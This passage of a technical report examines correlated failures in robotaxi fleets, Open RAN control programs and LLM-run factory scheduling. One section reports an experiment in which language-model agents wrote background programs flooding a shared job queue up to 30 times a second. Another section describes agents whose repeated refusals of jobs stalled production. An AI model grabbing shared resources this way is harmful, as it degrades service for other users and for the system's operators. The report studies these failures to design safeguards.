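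The difference between independent requests and requests with a shared cause grows with the fleet. If 829 cars each had the same 1 percent probability of needing help, independently of one another, about eight would need it at any moment, and the chance of needing more than 25 assistants would be less than one in a million. If an event made a fifth of the cars request help at once, there would be 166 requests. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. They served a fleet of more than 2,500 vehicles in several cities, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). That is one assistant for roughly 36 cars, although Waymo declined to give an official ratio at the hearing.

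### More stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. The police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. One passenger spent nearly two hours on a 20-minute journey, part of it on an elevated ring road, and customer service did not answer. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) quotes Zhu Xichan of Tongji University, who thought the cause was more likely a broken link between the cars and the company's central computers than a fault in the driving software.

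A column on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), goes further and says the lost link triggered a safety rule that stopped each car where it was. Neither account is an official finding. If they are right, the Wuhan cars shared a connection as the San Francisco cars shared a help desk, and in both cities a rule that is cautious for one car blocked roads when many cars followed it at once. But Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 vehicles, so most of them may have kept going, for reasons the reports don't explain.

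The authorities reacted to the fleet as a whole, and a few weeks later Beijing suspended new autonomous driving permits nationwide (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). The permits were available again by late July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*).

Waymo's later troubles had other triggers. On 4 July 2026, holiday gridlock in San Francisco held up its cars for so long that some ran out of battery and blocked the traffic themselves (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, citing repeated incidents of this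 kind. The November incident alone is weak evidence of a shared flaw, since three human drivers might also follow each other into a closed lane, but the repetition makes such a flaw more likely.

Two weeks later, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo cars again blocked junctions, and the company paused its service, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). It stopped the service before the next storms, on 23 November, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported. Pausing early prevents a fleet from blocking the streets in a flood, but passengers lose every ride it would have given.

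### Language-model agents that make the same choice

Sharing a language model can be enough to make agents fail together, without any outside event. Anthropic tested this in experiments reported in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In one experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that repeatedly asked the system to take their jobs, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

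Each agent had a reason to flood the queue. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second and the system picks among the requests at random, so each agent gets a tenth of the jobs. If one agent switches to 30 requests a second, it gets 30 out of every 39 jobs, or 77 percent. Once all ten have switched, each is back at a tenth, but the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. If turning down a request uses some of the system's capacity, every agent ends up with fewer jobs than before.

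Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of agents in that run or the number of jobs the system could have accepted, so the ratio measures wasted requests, not lost work. The agents were also competing for places, so this was partly a conflict of aims in Hammond and colleagues' terms.

The other result shows agents making the same choice without competing. At the start of an early experiment in which a team had to build a game, 30 agents running the same model came online at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, under any name. Eighteen of them chose "mvp-game-loop". A branch name needs to distinguish one agent's work from another's, so an obvious name is a poor choice if the other agents are likely to choose it too. The two robots at the aisle had a similar problem, since their identical software gave them no basis for deciding which should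 go first.

Letting agents message each other does not automatically stop them from acting alike. When Anthropic asked a group of agents that could communicate to each build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because their different backgrounds will give them different contexts and they probably won't all be Claude models. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. The 18 identical names come from a single run with one model, one prompt and one starting moment, so the 60 percent figure should not be used as an estimate for agents at work in a company. But an outage can make contexts more alike just when variety would help, for instance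 if every agent receives the same error message in the same second.

### Remedies and what they cost

*Random back-off* makes each agent wait for a random time before it tries again. If 18 agents each pick one of 18 time slots, a given agent has its slot to itself with probability $(17/18)^{17}$, or 38 percent. With 180 slots the probability rises to 91 percent, but the average wait rises from 9.5 slots to 90.5. The longer wait is acceptable for a computing job but much less so for a car in the middle of a junction. The delay should come from a random-number generator, because agents that tend to choose the same name may well choose the same "random" delay.

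*Quotas* limit what each agent can take. If each agent is limited to one request every ten seconds, ten agents together send at most one request a second on average, however many they try to send. Quotas work even if the agents compete, as long as the system enforces them and an agent can't get round them by starting more programs. The drawback is that capacity goes unused when some agents are idle and others have urgent work.

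*Staggered starts* let later agents observe what earlier ones have done. If the 30 agents had started a minute apart and checked the list of branches, each could have avoided the names already there, but the last would have started 29 minutes late. Operators can also stagger software updates so that a new fault reaches only part of the fleet, although old and new versions then share the road for a while. Staggering does not protect against a power cut, which affects all the cars at once, but it can help afterwards. Waymo returned its parked cars to the depots in waves.

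*Varied models* reduce the number of agents that share one flaw. If five of the ten cars run one system and five another, and each system has an independent 1 percent trigger, at least one group needs help about twice as often as when all ten run the same system, but all ten need it together only 1 time in 10,000. The operator has to test and maintain two systems, one of which may be worse, and cars running different systems may follow different conventions when they meet. Variety helps much less if both systems depend on the same help desk or network.

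*Spare human capacity* is the most direct answer to an overloaded help desk. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should make sure backup remote staff exist for catastrophic failures. In the example with 829 cars, going from 25 assistants to 166 means paying 141 more people who are almost always idle. An operator could train other employees to step in, but they would need regular practice, and a citywide emergency may keep them busy too.

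The alternative is to make the cars need less help. In Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle story, engineering professor William Riggs argued that cars with the authority to proceed without the extra check could have resolved the jams. China's draft mandatory standard similarly requires a car to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance with its own systems. Cars that decide for themselves avoid the queue for help, but they also lose a second opinion. If the software misjudges a certain kind of junction, every car may make the same mistake there, which can do more harm than a long wait.

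### A common trigger at full load

The test for this problem applies one trigger to the whole fleet at its busiest hour. For robotaxis, a simulation would turn off the traffic signals in a third of the city while all the cars are on the road, and send the cars' requests for help to a normally staffed help desk. The test mainly measures the longest queue, the longest wait, how many cars stand in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, and how long the system takes to recover once the signals are back. Raising the share of affected cars step by step shows where waiting times start to climb. The smaller outages that Waymo had handled well probably affected too few cars to reach that point.

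A simulation can't show how tired or confused assistants would respond, so an operator also needs drills in which real staff handle a surge of test requests while the city's dispatchers call the hotline. It should then repeat the test with the connection to the cars cut, as may have happened in Wuhan, because a message marking a region as blacked out is useless if it can't reach the cars. Koopman wants regulators to require such proof for earthquakes. A pass covers only the triggers the testers thought to include, so a fleet that copes with traffic lights that are out may still stop in a flood.

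For language-model agents, the equivalent test is to start every copy at the same moment with the same instructions, then count how many different choices they make and how many requests they send to each shared service. Because of Anthropic's caveat, a second run is needed in which each agent has the files, history and instructions it would have at work. If the copies no longer make identical choices, the tester can introduce a shared event, such as a service rejecting every request for a minute, and check whether they all start retrying at the same time.

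## Mobile networks: separately built controllers that work against each other

In a modern mobile network, the control programs may come from several companies and pursue different goals, unlike the robotaxis in San Francisco, which all ran one company's software and reacted alike. Two of these programs can undo each other's work, even if each performs well in its maker's tests.

### Programs that adjust a radio network

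The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio, mainly through base stations. Traditionally, an operator bought the RAN from a single vendor, who dealt with any clashes between the network's functions. Open RAN divides the equipment into parts with published interfaces, so the operator can combine products from different vendors. The O-RAN Alliance, a consortium of operators, vendors and research institutions, writes the specifications.

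The operator can also install control programs on the network. Programs called xApps act at intervals of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and rApps handle slower tasks. They read measurements such as data rates and queue lengths, then change settings such as a base station's transmit power or the tilt of its antenna. Many of them are trained policies. Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025), in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, explain that developers must train and validate each model offline before it can enter the catalogue that operators choose from. These checks can't cover every combination of programs, because it is hard to predict which ones will run at the same time.

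A central planner would in principle avoid the problem, but *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach as impractical for a network with thousands of components that must be controlled in real time. The alternative is a group of programs that each control a few settings.

### A throughput program and an energy saver

A base station divides its spectrum into resource blocks and assigns them to users. In the main example of Brach del Prever and colleagues, two programs both controlled how many of 50 blocks went to a group of users with heavy data traffic, such as video. One maximised throughput, the amount of data delivered per second, while the other saved energy by assigning very few blocks.

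When each program ran alone, the throughput program achieved a median of about 4 megabits per second (Mbps), and the energy saver kept the allocation at about 5 blocks. When both ran, they kept overwriting each other's setting, and the allocation swung up and down. Throughput was about 50 percent lower than with the throughput program alone, and the network used more blocks than with the energy saver alone.

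The swings can do more damage than a steady compromise. Suppose the users need 4 Mbps, each block carries 0.2 Mbps, and the base station drops any data that doesn't fit, so 20 blocks are enough. If one program sets 36 blocks and the other sets 5, each for half the time, throughput alternates between 4 and 1 Mbps and averages 2.5 Mbps. The average allocation is 20.5 blocks, which would have carried all the data if held constant.

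The two programs in the experiment were much simpler than their names suggest. Each drew a new random allocation every 250 milliseconds, one around a high average and the other around a low one, and neither reacted to the throughput it achieved. The experiment also used the number of blocks as a stand-in for energy. It is good evidence of what happens when two controllers overwrite the same setting, but it doesn't show how two trained policies would respond to each other.

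### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three types of conflict:

- In a *direct conflict*, two programs control the same setting. For example, one raises a base station's transmit power to improve coverage while another lowers it to save energy.
- In an *indirect conflict*, two programs control different settings that affect the same result. One may change the signal offset at which phones switch to a neighbouring cell, while another tilts the antenna. Both changes move the boundary between the cells.
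- In an *implicit conflict*, two programs have different settings and different targets, but interfere through a link that is hard to observe. For example, one program changes a cell's bandwidth to use the spectrum more efficiently. This changes the number of blocks available to a second program, which divides them among groups of users.

*Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the source of the last example, calls a conflict implicit if one program's setting influences the other's. Brach del Prever and colleagues instead distinguish indirect from implicit conflicts by whether anyone can observe the link. An operator can find direct conflicts by comparing lists of settings, but must know how the network responds to find indirect or implicit ones. As of 2025, Sharma and colleagues found no standardised way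 to detect or resolve any of the three types, although the Alliance had published a technical report on the subject.

Many of these cases involve conflicting aims, like the rival carriers at the warehouse aisle. But here one operator owns the whole network and can choose how much throughput to give up to save a given amount of energy. To decide, it needs to know which programs will conflict and how much each conflict will reduce performance.

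### How PACIFISTA predicts a conflict

PACIFISTA is a method for estimating this before the operator deploys the programs. It has five steps.

1. *Profile each program in a sandbox*, a test environment that imitates the network. The tester chooses an operating condition, such as a certain number of phones with certain movements and traffic, and also specifies the settings that the program doesn't control. The program then runs while the tester records the values it chooses and the network's performance.
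2. *Draw the links as graphs.* One graph links programs to the settings they control, and those settings to any others they affect. A second graph links settings to performance measures. If arrows from two programs lead to the same setting or the same performance measure, a conflict is possible.
3. *Compare the programs' distributions.* For each setting and performance measure, the method calculates how far apart the two profiles are.
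4. *Score the severity.* The method combines the distances for the performance measures that matter to the operator, for instance as a weighted average. It does this separately for each operating condition, because two programs may clash only when the network is busy.
5. *Decide what to deploy.* The operator sets a tolerance and ranks the programs by priority. The method adds programs in that order, leaving out any whose severity score with an already selected program exceeds the tolerance.

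The third step uses two main distances. Let $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$ be the shares of samples at or below $x$ for the two programs, and let $L$ be the width of the range of values. The distances are

$$D_{\text{K-S}} = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|, \qquad D_{\text{INT}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\int |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|\,dx}.$$

The first is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The second depends on the area between them. Suppose one program always assigns 40 blocks and another always assigns 35, on a scale from 0 to 50. The first distance is 1, its maximum, because the programs never assign the same number. The second is $\sqrt{5/50}$, or 0.32. If the other program assigned 5 blocks instead of 35, the first distance would still be 1, but the second would rise to $\sqrt{35/50}$, or 0.84. The first distance is therefore useful for detecting a disagreement and the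 second for measuring its size.

### Losses between similar and opposed programs

Brach del Prever and colleagues tested the method on Colosseum, a wireless network emulator, in a scenario based on part of Rome. One base station served six phones within 50 metres, divided into groups for heavy data traffic, traffic that needs short delays, and small devices such as sensors. Five programs chose allocations at random around different averages, and three were policies trained by reinforcement learning. The team collected at least 3,000 samples per program and group.

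The main results compare one random program, which favoured the heavy-traffic group, with two others. With a similar program, that group had 8.6 percent fewer blocks and 16.4 percent less throughput, and the severity score was 0.21. With the most different program, it had 26 percent fewer blocks and 31.8 percent less throughput, and the severity score was 0.59. The allocation also swung more widely the more the programs differed in an eight-minute run that added the other programs one at a time.

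Brach del Prever and colleagues describe these percentages in one place as changes when two programs run together, and in another as differences between the programs. The first reading fits better, because the energy saver alone kept the allocation near 5 of 50 blocks, which is probably far more than 26 percent below the other program's level. But on that reading, the 31.8 percent loss seems to involve the same pair of programs as the opening example, where the loss was about 50 percent, and the paper doesn't explain why the two figures differ.

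The same disagreement could help another group of users. With the similar program, the group that needed short delays had 51 percent more blocks and an 84 percent shorter queue of waiting data. An operator that looked only at total throughput would miss this benefit.

The tolerance strongly affects which programs can run together. At 0.25, only the similar program could join the first one. At 0.5, two more could join, but the most different program still could not. The published scores also probably contain an error. Two programs have a severity of zero with each other, which would mean identical performance, but their scores against the first program are 0.33 and 0.59. An operator relying on that zero would deploy the pair without further checks.

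### Can single profiles predict joint behaviour?

The severity score is based on what each program does alone, so it can miss effects that appear only when programs run together, such as differences in timing. Suppose two programs each assign 10 blocks half the time and 40 blocks the other half, and one always assigns 10 when the other assigns 40. Their distributions are identical, so both distances are zero even though their assignments always differ.

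A trained program may also behave differently alongside another, because the other program changes the measurements it responds to. The tests by Brach del Prever and colleagues could not reveal this, because their random programs ignored those measurements and drew allocations in the same way whether or not another program was running. Severity scores in the tests rose with the loss of throughput, which supports the method for random programs, but their unchanging behavior makes them the easiest case.

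The profiles predicted little conflict among the three trained programs, which shared a goal, but the paper reports no run in which two of them controlled the network together. Cinemre and colleagues ran such a test with two other trained programs, in a simulation of four radio units and 16 users. One program set the transmit power for each group of resource blocks, and the other assigned the groups to users. Both were trained to transmit as much data as possible, the first with resource blocks divided equally and the second with power divided equally.

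Running the two programs together reduced performance in every scenario. The loss was 5 percent with little traffic and slow-moving users, and 16 percent with heavy traffic and fast-moving users. Sometimes the power program put power into blocks that no user had. At other times, one user got many blocks but too little power to use them well. A score that compares the programs' separate throughputs could easily be low despite this miscoordination, because two programs that both do well alone have similar results.

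A tester can use PACIFISTA to run two programs together and profile them as one, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty programs form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each combination needs a run under every operating condition. Brach del Prever and colleagues leave for future work how to predict the performance loss from the severity score and what happens when programs act at different times.

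The sandbox may also behave more smoothly than a real network. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) compares a simulation with a hardware testbed that used five commercial phones. In the simulation, the load on each part of the network changed smoothly. On the testbed, it jumped by tens of percentage points between control cycles, so the program under test had to average its measurements over three cycles. Decisions followed the same general pattern in both, but the numbers were not expected to match.

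A practical test would use profiles of individual controllers to find pairs that may conflict, then run those pairs together at high load while varying how often and in what order they act. It should also run some low-scoring pairs this way to catch conflicts the profiles missed. These sandbox runs are only one stage of a wider test programme.

### Training together, taking turns and compromising

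*Joint training* addresses the cause of these conflicts by having the programs learn together. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *QACM*, cite an earlier study in which a power program and a resource program trained as a team delivered more data and lost fewer packets than programs trained without teamwork. But vendors may refuse to cooperate and share the data this requires, and the operator may later install a combination that wasn't trained together. Merging several programs into one avoids some of these difficulties, but it can make the operator dependent on a single vendor again.

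*Scheduling* leaves the programs unchanged and decides which may act. Cinemre and colleagues trained a scheduler that chose between their two programs based on traffic and user speed. This worked better than always running both, but worse than running either alone. When the scheduler switched a program off, the program's last decision stayed in force and may have become outdated as users moved.

The researchers then gave the scheduler two simple alternatives, dividing power equally and dividing blocks equally. This version outperformed every other arrangement, including each program alone. The improvement makes sense because the scheduler could now switch off one program and restore the equal division the other had trained with. It could run the better program alone in each situation and use both only when that helped. However, the scheduler itself needs training, and may need more for a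 new program or goal.

*Run-time mitigation* changes the disputed setting instead of choosing one program. In the QACM method, each program predicts its performance at every possible value of the setting, and the operator sets a minimum performance level for each program. The method then searches for a value that meets as many of these minimums as possible and keeps the remaining shortfalls small.

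Wadud and colleagues tested QACM on a direct conflict over transmit power in a simulation with two base stations and ten phones. A coverage program requested 40 dBm (10 watts) and an energy saver requested 6 dBm (about 0.004 watts). An older method set the power to 6 dBm, which left throughput 39 percent below its minimum. QACM set it to 15 dBm, which reduced the shortfall to 3 percent and kept power consumption exactly at its limit.

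A compromise between two programs can harm a third. In one of the paper's worked examples, the value that satisfied two programs pushed another below its minimum. When QACM recalculated with all three, it kept the same value because that still satisfied two of them. If the same conflict recurs, the third program could fall below its minimum every time unless the operator gives it more weight. The method also depends on accurate predictions. The simulation used simple rules for the programs and left out the controller platform that real xApps run on.

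### Leaving some conflicts alone

Intervening also takes computing time, adds messages and delay, and may block a useful change to prevent a problem that would have disappeared by itself. Two papers from October and November 2026 therefore propose *triage*, in which the controller tolerates a conflict, waits for more evidence, or intervenes.

Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, estimate the harm a conflict would do and calculate the utility of intervening, which is the expected benefit minus the cost. The controller intervenes if the utility is clearly positive and the estimate is reliable enough. It tolerates the conflict if the utility is clearly negative, and otherwise defers the decision. After two deferrals, it has to intervene. In 30 simulated runs with four programs, it deferred 66.8 percent of conflicts, intervened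 in 19.8 percent and tolerated 13.4 percent. The table compares this with two simpler rules.

| Rule | Interventions per run | Utility per intervention | Utility per conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always intervene | 118.3 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Intervene if the expected benefit exceeds the cost | 53.0 | 0.103 | 0.047 |
| Triage | 23.4 | 0.132 | 0.027 |

Wadud and colleagues emphasise that triage achieved 3.9 times the utility per intervention of always intervening. But the utility already includes the cost of intervening, so an operator that trusts these estimates should care more about the final column, where triage came last. Waiting could still be worthwhile if the estimates are unreliable. We can't tell from this experiment, because it applied the rules to scores calculated in advance and did not simulate what happened after each decision. Almost half of the interventions took place only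 because the limit on delays had been reached.

The later paper, *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026), does simulate the consequences. In it, a coverage program raises transmit power and an energy saver lowers it. The controller must keep the weakest phone's signal at or above −95 dBm. It predicts the signal's next strength by adding the requested power changes to its current strength, and allows for an error of 3.36 decibels either way, which covered 95 percent of errors in earlier runs.

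If one program requests a 1-decibel increase and the other a 1-decibel decrease, the predicted signal stays the same. At −90 dBm, even the pessimistic prediction of −93.36 is strong enough, so the controller allows both requests. At −102 dBm, even the optimistic prediction of −98.64 is too weak, so the controller shrinks or blocks the power reduction. At −95 dBm, the outcome is uncertain, so the controller holds back the power reduction for up to two half-second cycles.

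The simulation had 13 base stations and 117 phones. The table gives averages over 20 runs with random conditions that were not used to set the margin. The fixed-priority rule always favoured the coverage program.

| Rule | Throughput (Mbps) | Energy (joules) | Signal too weak at decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.40 | 4,512.7 | 92.8% |
| Fixed priority | 76.80 | 4,425.6 | 78.5% |
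| Triage | 80.15 | 4,396.3 | 58.2% |

Triage had the best result in every column, although the signal was still too weak at more than half of the decisions. Surprisingly, fixed priority used less energy than letting both requests through, even though it always rejected the energy saver's cuts. Wadud and colleagues don't explain why.

They also report 30 percent fewer interventions, based on one run with 400 conflicts. Fixed priority intervened in all 400, whereas triage intervened in 280, deferred 101 and tolerated 19. But a deferral also blocks the power cut for a time. If deferrals count as interventions, triage intervened in 381 conflicts, less than 5 percent fewer than fixed priority. Triage left very few conflicts alone, so most of its advantage probably came from adjusting the size and timing of the power cuts. The test covered one direct conflict between two programs, and its predictor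 ignored buildings blocking the signal and phones switching between cells, both of which would occur in a busy city network.

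## Factory scheduling under four chains of command

When a factory job needs a machine, the head office, a department or the crew at the machine could assign one, and each knows something the others don't. *When Does Hierarchy Help?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares different chains of command in a simulated factory called DESBench. Language models make the decisions at three levels: the plant, its areas (departments), and the cells within each area, where the machines are.

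### The simulated factory

Each run has ten jobs. In the main tests, every job needs four operations in a fixed order, and the plant has five areas with four, three, two, two and one cells. Moving a job between cells takes time. Machines break down and may need a new setup for a different kind of work. A cell normally has room for one incoming job. If that space is full, the next job waits, which can hold up the work behind it. Budgets limit energy use, carbon emissions and unfinished work.

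DESBench is a discrete-event simulation, so its clock jumps from one event to the next, such as an arrival, a breakdown or the end of an operation. An agent acts only when an event requires a decision. It then gets a summary of its own surroundings and a numbered list of legal actions, and returns the number of the one it chooses. No agent observes the full state of the factory, but one agent's choice can fill a buffer or use up energy that another will need later.

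DESBench's main design choice is to keep the factory, the jobs and the budgets the same and change only the coordination protocol, so no protocol can do better because it had an easier factory. But the protocol also changes what each agent is told and which actions it can choose from. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that researchers comparing team structures often mistake access to more information for better coordination, and DESBench doesn't fully separate the two.

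### One job under four protocols

Suppose a job needs its second operation and area B has two suitable cells, B1 and B2. The protocols differ in how the job reaches a cell and in what happens if B1's machine has broken down.

- *Centralised:* The plant picks B1 directly, and B1 has to accept. If the assignment fails, the plant picks another cell.
- *Hierarchical:* The plant picks area B, area B picks B1, and B1 has to accept. If B1 can't do the work, area B has no authority to send the job to B2. The problem goes back up to the plant, which has to route the job again.
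- *Heterarchical:* Cells bid for the job instead of waiting for orders, and a mediating program awards it. B1 may refuse the contract, in which case the mediator tries to settle the job elsewhere before a fallback applies.
- *Holonic:* The name comes from "holon", a unit that is both a whole and a part of something larger. The plant picks area B and area B picks B1, but B1 may refuse. Area B can then offer the job to B2, and the plant steps in only when the area has run out of options.

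These rules apply to jobs that still need a place. If a machine breaks down during an operation, the simulator handles it the same way under all four protocols. The machine stays out of use until it is repaired, then resumes the interrupted work where possible.

The centralised protocol is weaker than the central planner described at the start of this report, because the plant assigns one job at a time from summaries and never computes a joint plan for all ten.

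### Results

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen-3.5, each in two agent frameworks, LangGraph and AgentScope. They used three scenarios for the large factory: one where jobs have many possible routes, one where a few fast cells attract too much work, and one where slow cells late in the process worsen the effects of poor early choices. They ran each combination of protocol, model and framework ten times per scenario, for a total of 30 runs.

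The measures fall into four groups. *Effectiveness* covers how long the run lasts, how late the jobs are and how many get finished. *Constraint alignment* covers how often and how far the factory exceeds its budgets. *Coordination efficiency* counts decisions and messages. *Robustness* covers unfinished work and runs that stop early, for instance because of deadlock or lack of progress. The table gives averages over the six combinations of model and framework.

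| Protocol | Jobs finished (of 10) | Length of run (time units) | Total lateness of finished jobs | Budget violations | Messages | Runs stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 9.8 | 76 | 250 | 32 | 118 | 3% |
| Hierarchical | 8.9 | 62 | 141 | 52 | 112 | 20% |
| Heterarchical | 9.5 | 64 | 148 | 55 | 319 | 9% |
| Holonic | 5.2 | 38 | 68 | 24 | 93 | 68% |

The holonic factory had the shortest runs, the least lateness and the fewest violations, but it left almost half of its jobs unfinished. With GPT-5.4 in LangGraph, its average run ended after 26 time units with 2.8 jobs done. Time is counted only until the run ends, and lateness is measured only for finished jobs, so a factory that stalls early scores well on both. Wang and colleagues point this out and advise against judging a protocol by a single measure.

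### Why each protocol fell short

The centralised protocol was robust but slow. Wang and colleagues conclude that it performs badly as the task gets harder, partly from a comparison with a smaller factory that had three areas, nine cells and three operations per job. Average lateness under the centralised protocol doubled from 113 in the small factory to 231 in the large factory's many-routes scenario. Under the hierarchical protocol, it rose from 35 to 124, and the share of runs that stopped early rose from zero to 23 percent, compared with 3 percent under the centralised protocol. Some of the increase must come from the extra operation per job. The centralised protocol was slower at both sizes, but these figures don't show that it deteriorates faster than the hierarchical one.

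In theory, central control shouldn't be slower, because a central planner with complete information could copy any schedule that the areas and cells would produce. In DESBench, though, the plant picks a cell in a single step, and the prompt requires the model to return a number with no reasoning. The hierarchical protocol breaks the same choice into smaller ones and uses about five decisions per operation instead of three. So the gap probably reflects how well a language model makes one large choice without reasoning, and is weak evidence about central control in general.

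The hierarchical protocol suffers from misalignment between levels. The plant chooses an area from a short summary, such as the number of active and waiting jobs and the energy used. In a sample decision that Wang and colleagues publish, all three available areas have identical summaries, so the plant has no basis for choosing between them. An area can also look free when the one cell that could do the work has a full buffer. The area may not correct the mistake on its own, and the plant may repeat it with the next job.

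Wang and colleagues also blame misalignment for the violations of the energy limit. But the heterarchical protocol had about as many, even though its cells could refuse work, so a strict chain of command can't be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is that faster factories run more machines at once, which uses more energy. The hierarchical and heterarchical factories both exceeded the limit for about 31 time units per run, compared with 8 for the slower centralised one.

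The heterarchical protocol finished almost as many jobs as the centralised one and was faster, but it used nearly three times as many messages. It used more than 460 per run with GPT-5.4 and about 245 with the other two models. Even with all these messages, GPT-5.4 in LangGraph finished every job in every run. However, the simulated clock stops while the models decide. Even in the small factory, a run with GPT-5.4 took about 11 to 20 minutes of real time, depending on the protocol and framework. On a real factory floor, jobs would keep arriving and machines might stand idle while the cells were bidding, so the simulation probably overstates this protocol's performance the most.

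The holonic protocol loses *global robustness*, the ability of the whole factory to keep going after a disruption. A cell that refuses a job protects its own budget, but another cell must then do the job. If one cell after another refuses, production stops even though every cell stays within its limits, much like the two cautious robots that both wait at a free aisle. The layout makes this worse, because an area with only one cell has no alternative after a refusal.

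Under the holonic protocol, the choice of model decided whether the factory worked, although Wang and colleagues describe differences between models as usually secondary to differences between protocols. Gemini-3-Flash finished 9 of 10 jobs on average, while GPT-5.4 finished about 3, and at least 93 percent of GPT-5.4's runs stopped early. In the small factory, Gemini's results in LangGraph were identical under the hierarchical and holonic protocols on all fifteen main measures, most likely because it never used its right to refuse. A tester should therefore count refusals and check how many were necessary.

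### When a team beats a single agent

DESBench compares teams with each other, so it can't show whether the factory needs a team. That requires a single-agent baseline, which is the score of one agent given the whole task and all the information. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on six other kinds of task. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. Single agents and teams had the same prompts and tools, and matched computing budgets.

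They compared the single agent with four kinds of team. *Independent* agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator hands out sub-tasks and checks the results. *Decentralised* agents debate until they reach a consensus. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and also lets the workers exchange messages. The centralised team divides work among subordinates, so it resembles DESBench's hierarchical protocol more than DESBench's centralised one.

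The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change with the best and worst team.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
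| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average change over all tasks and teams was −0.3 percent, but there were very large differences within that average. In the financial task, one agent could study regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft is a short sequence in which each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three turns. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Because the budget was fixed, every message between them left less for the task itself.

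Kim and colleagues also propose that once a single agent solves more than about 45 percent of the tasks, adding agents tends to lower the score. This threshold held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on the two benchmarks for software bugs and command-line work. But on the office tasks, a decentralised team improved on a single agent that already solved 62.9 percent. And when they allowed for similarity between results on the same benchmark, the threshold term in their statistical model was no longer significant. Whether a task splits into parts that agents can do separately seems a safer guide than the exact percentage.

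Because the budget was fixed, a loss shows only that a team was a poor use of that budget. A company can pay for more computing, which might change the result. The newest models in the study date from 2025. If the threshold holds at all, stronger models should need teams less often.

A factory has features of both extremes. Each area can work out its own details in parallel, as the financial analysts did. But every job goes through its operations in order, and one area's output can fill another's buffer. Kim and colleagues didn't test any task with this mixture, so their results don't predict whether a team would help.

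### How errors multiply

Kim and colleagues also measured what happens to mistakes in each kind of team. A team with a checker should make fewer errors. Suppose three agents each write one part of a report, and each part has a 10 percent chance of containing an error. If nobody checks the parts, the report has a $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27 percent, chance of containing at least one error. If an orchestrator catches three quarters of the errors, the chance falls to 2.5 percent for each part and 7 percent for the whole report.

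Their headline figures are consistent with this. Compared with a single agent, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 with independent agents, 7.8 in decentralised teams, 5.1 in hybrid teams and 4.4 in centralised teams. These factors cannot be ratios of failed tasks. The single agents failed 53.4 percent of tasks on average, so a team that failed every task would have only 1.87 times as many failures.

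The large factors come from an analysis of the text that agents produced while working, and estimate how much extra work coordination problems caused. For the tasks themselves, Kim and colleagues define a simpler ratio:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

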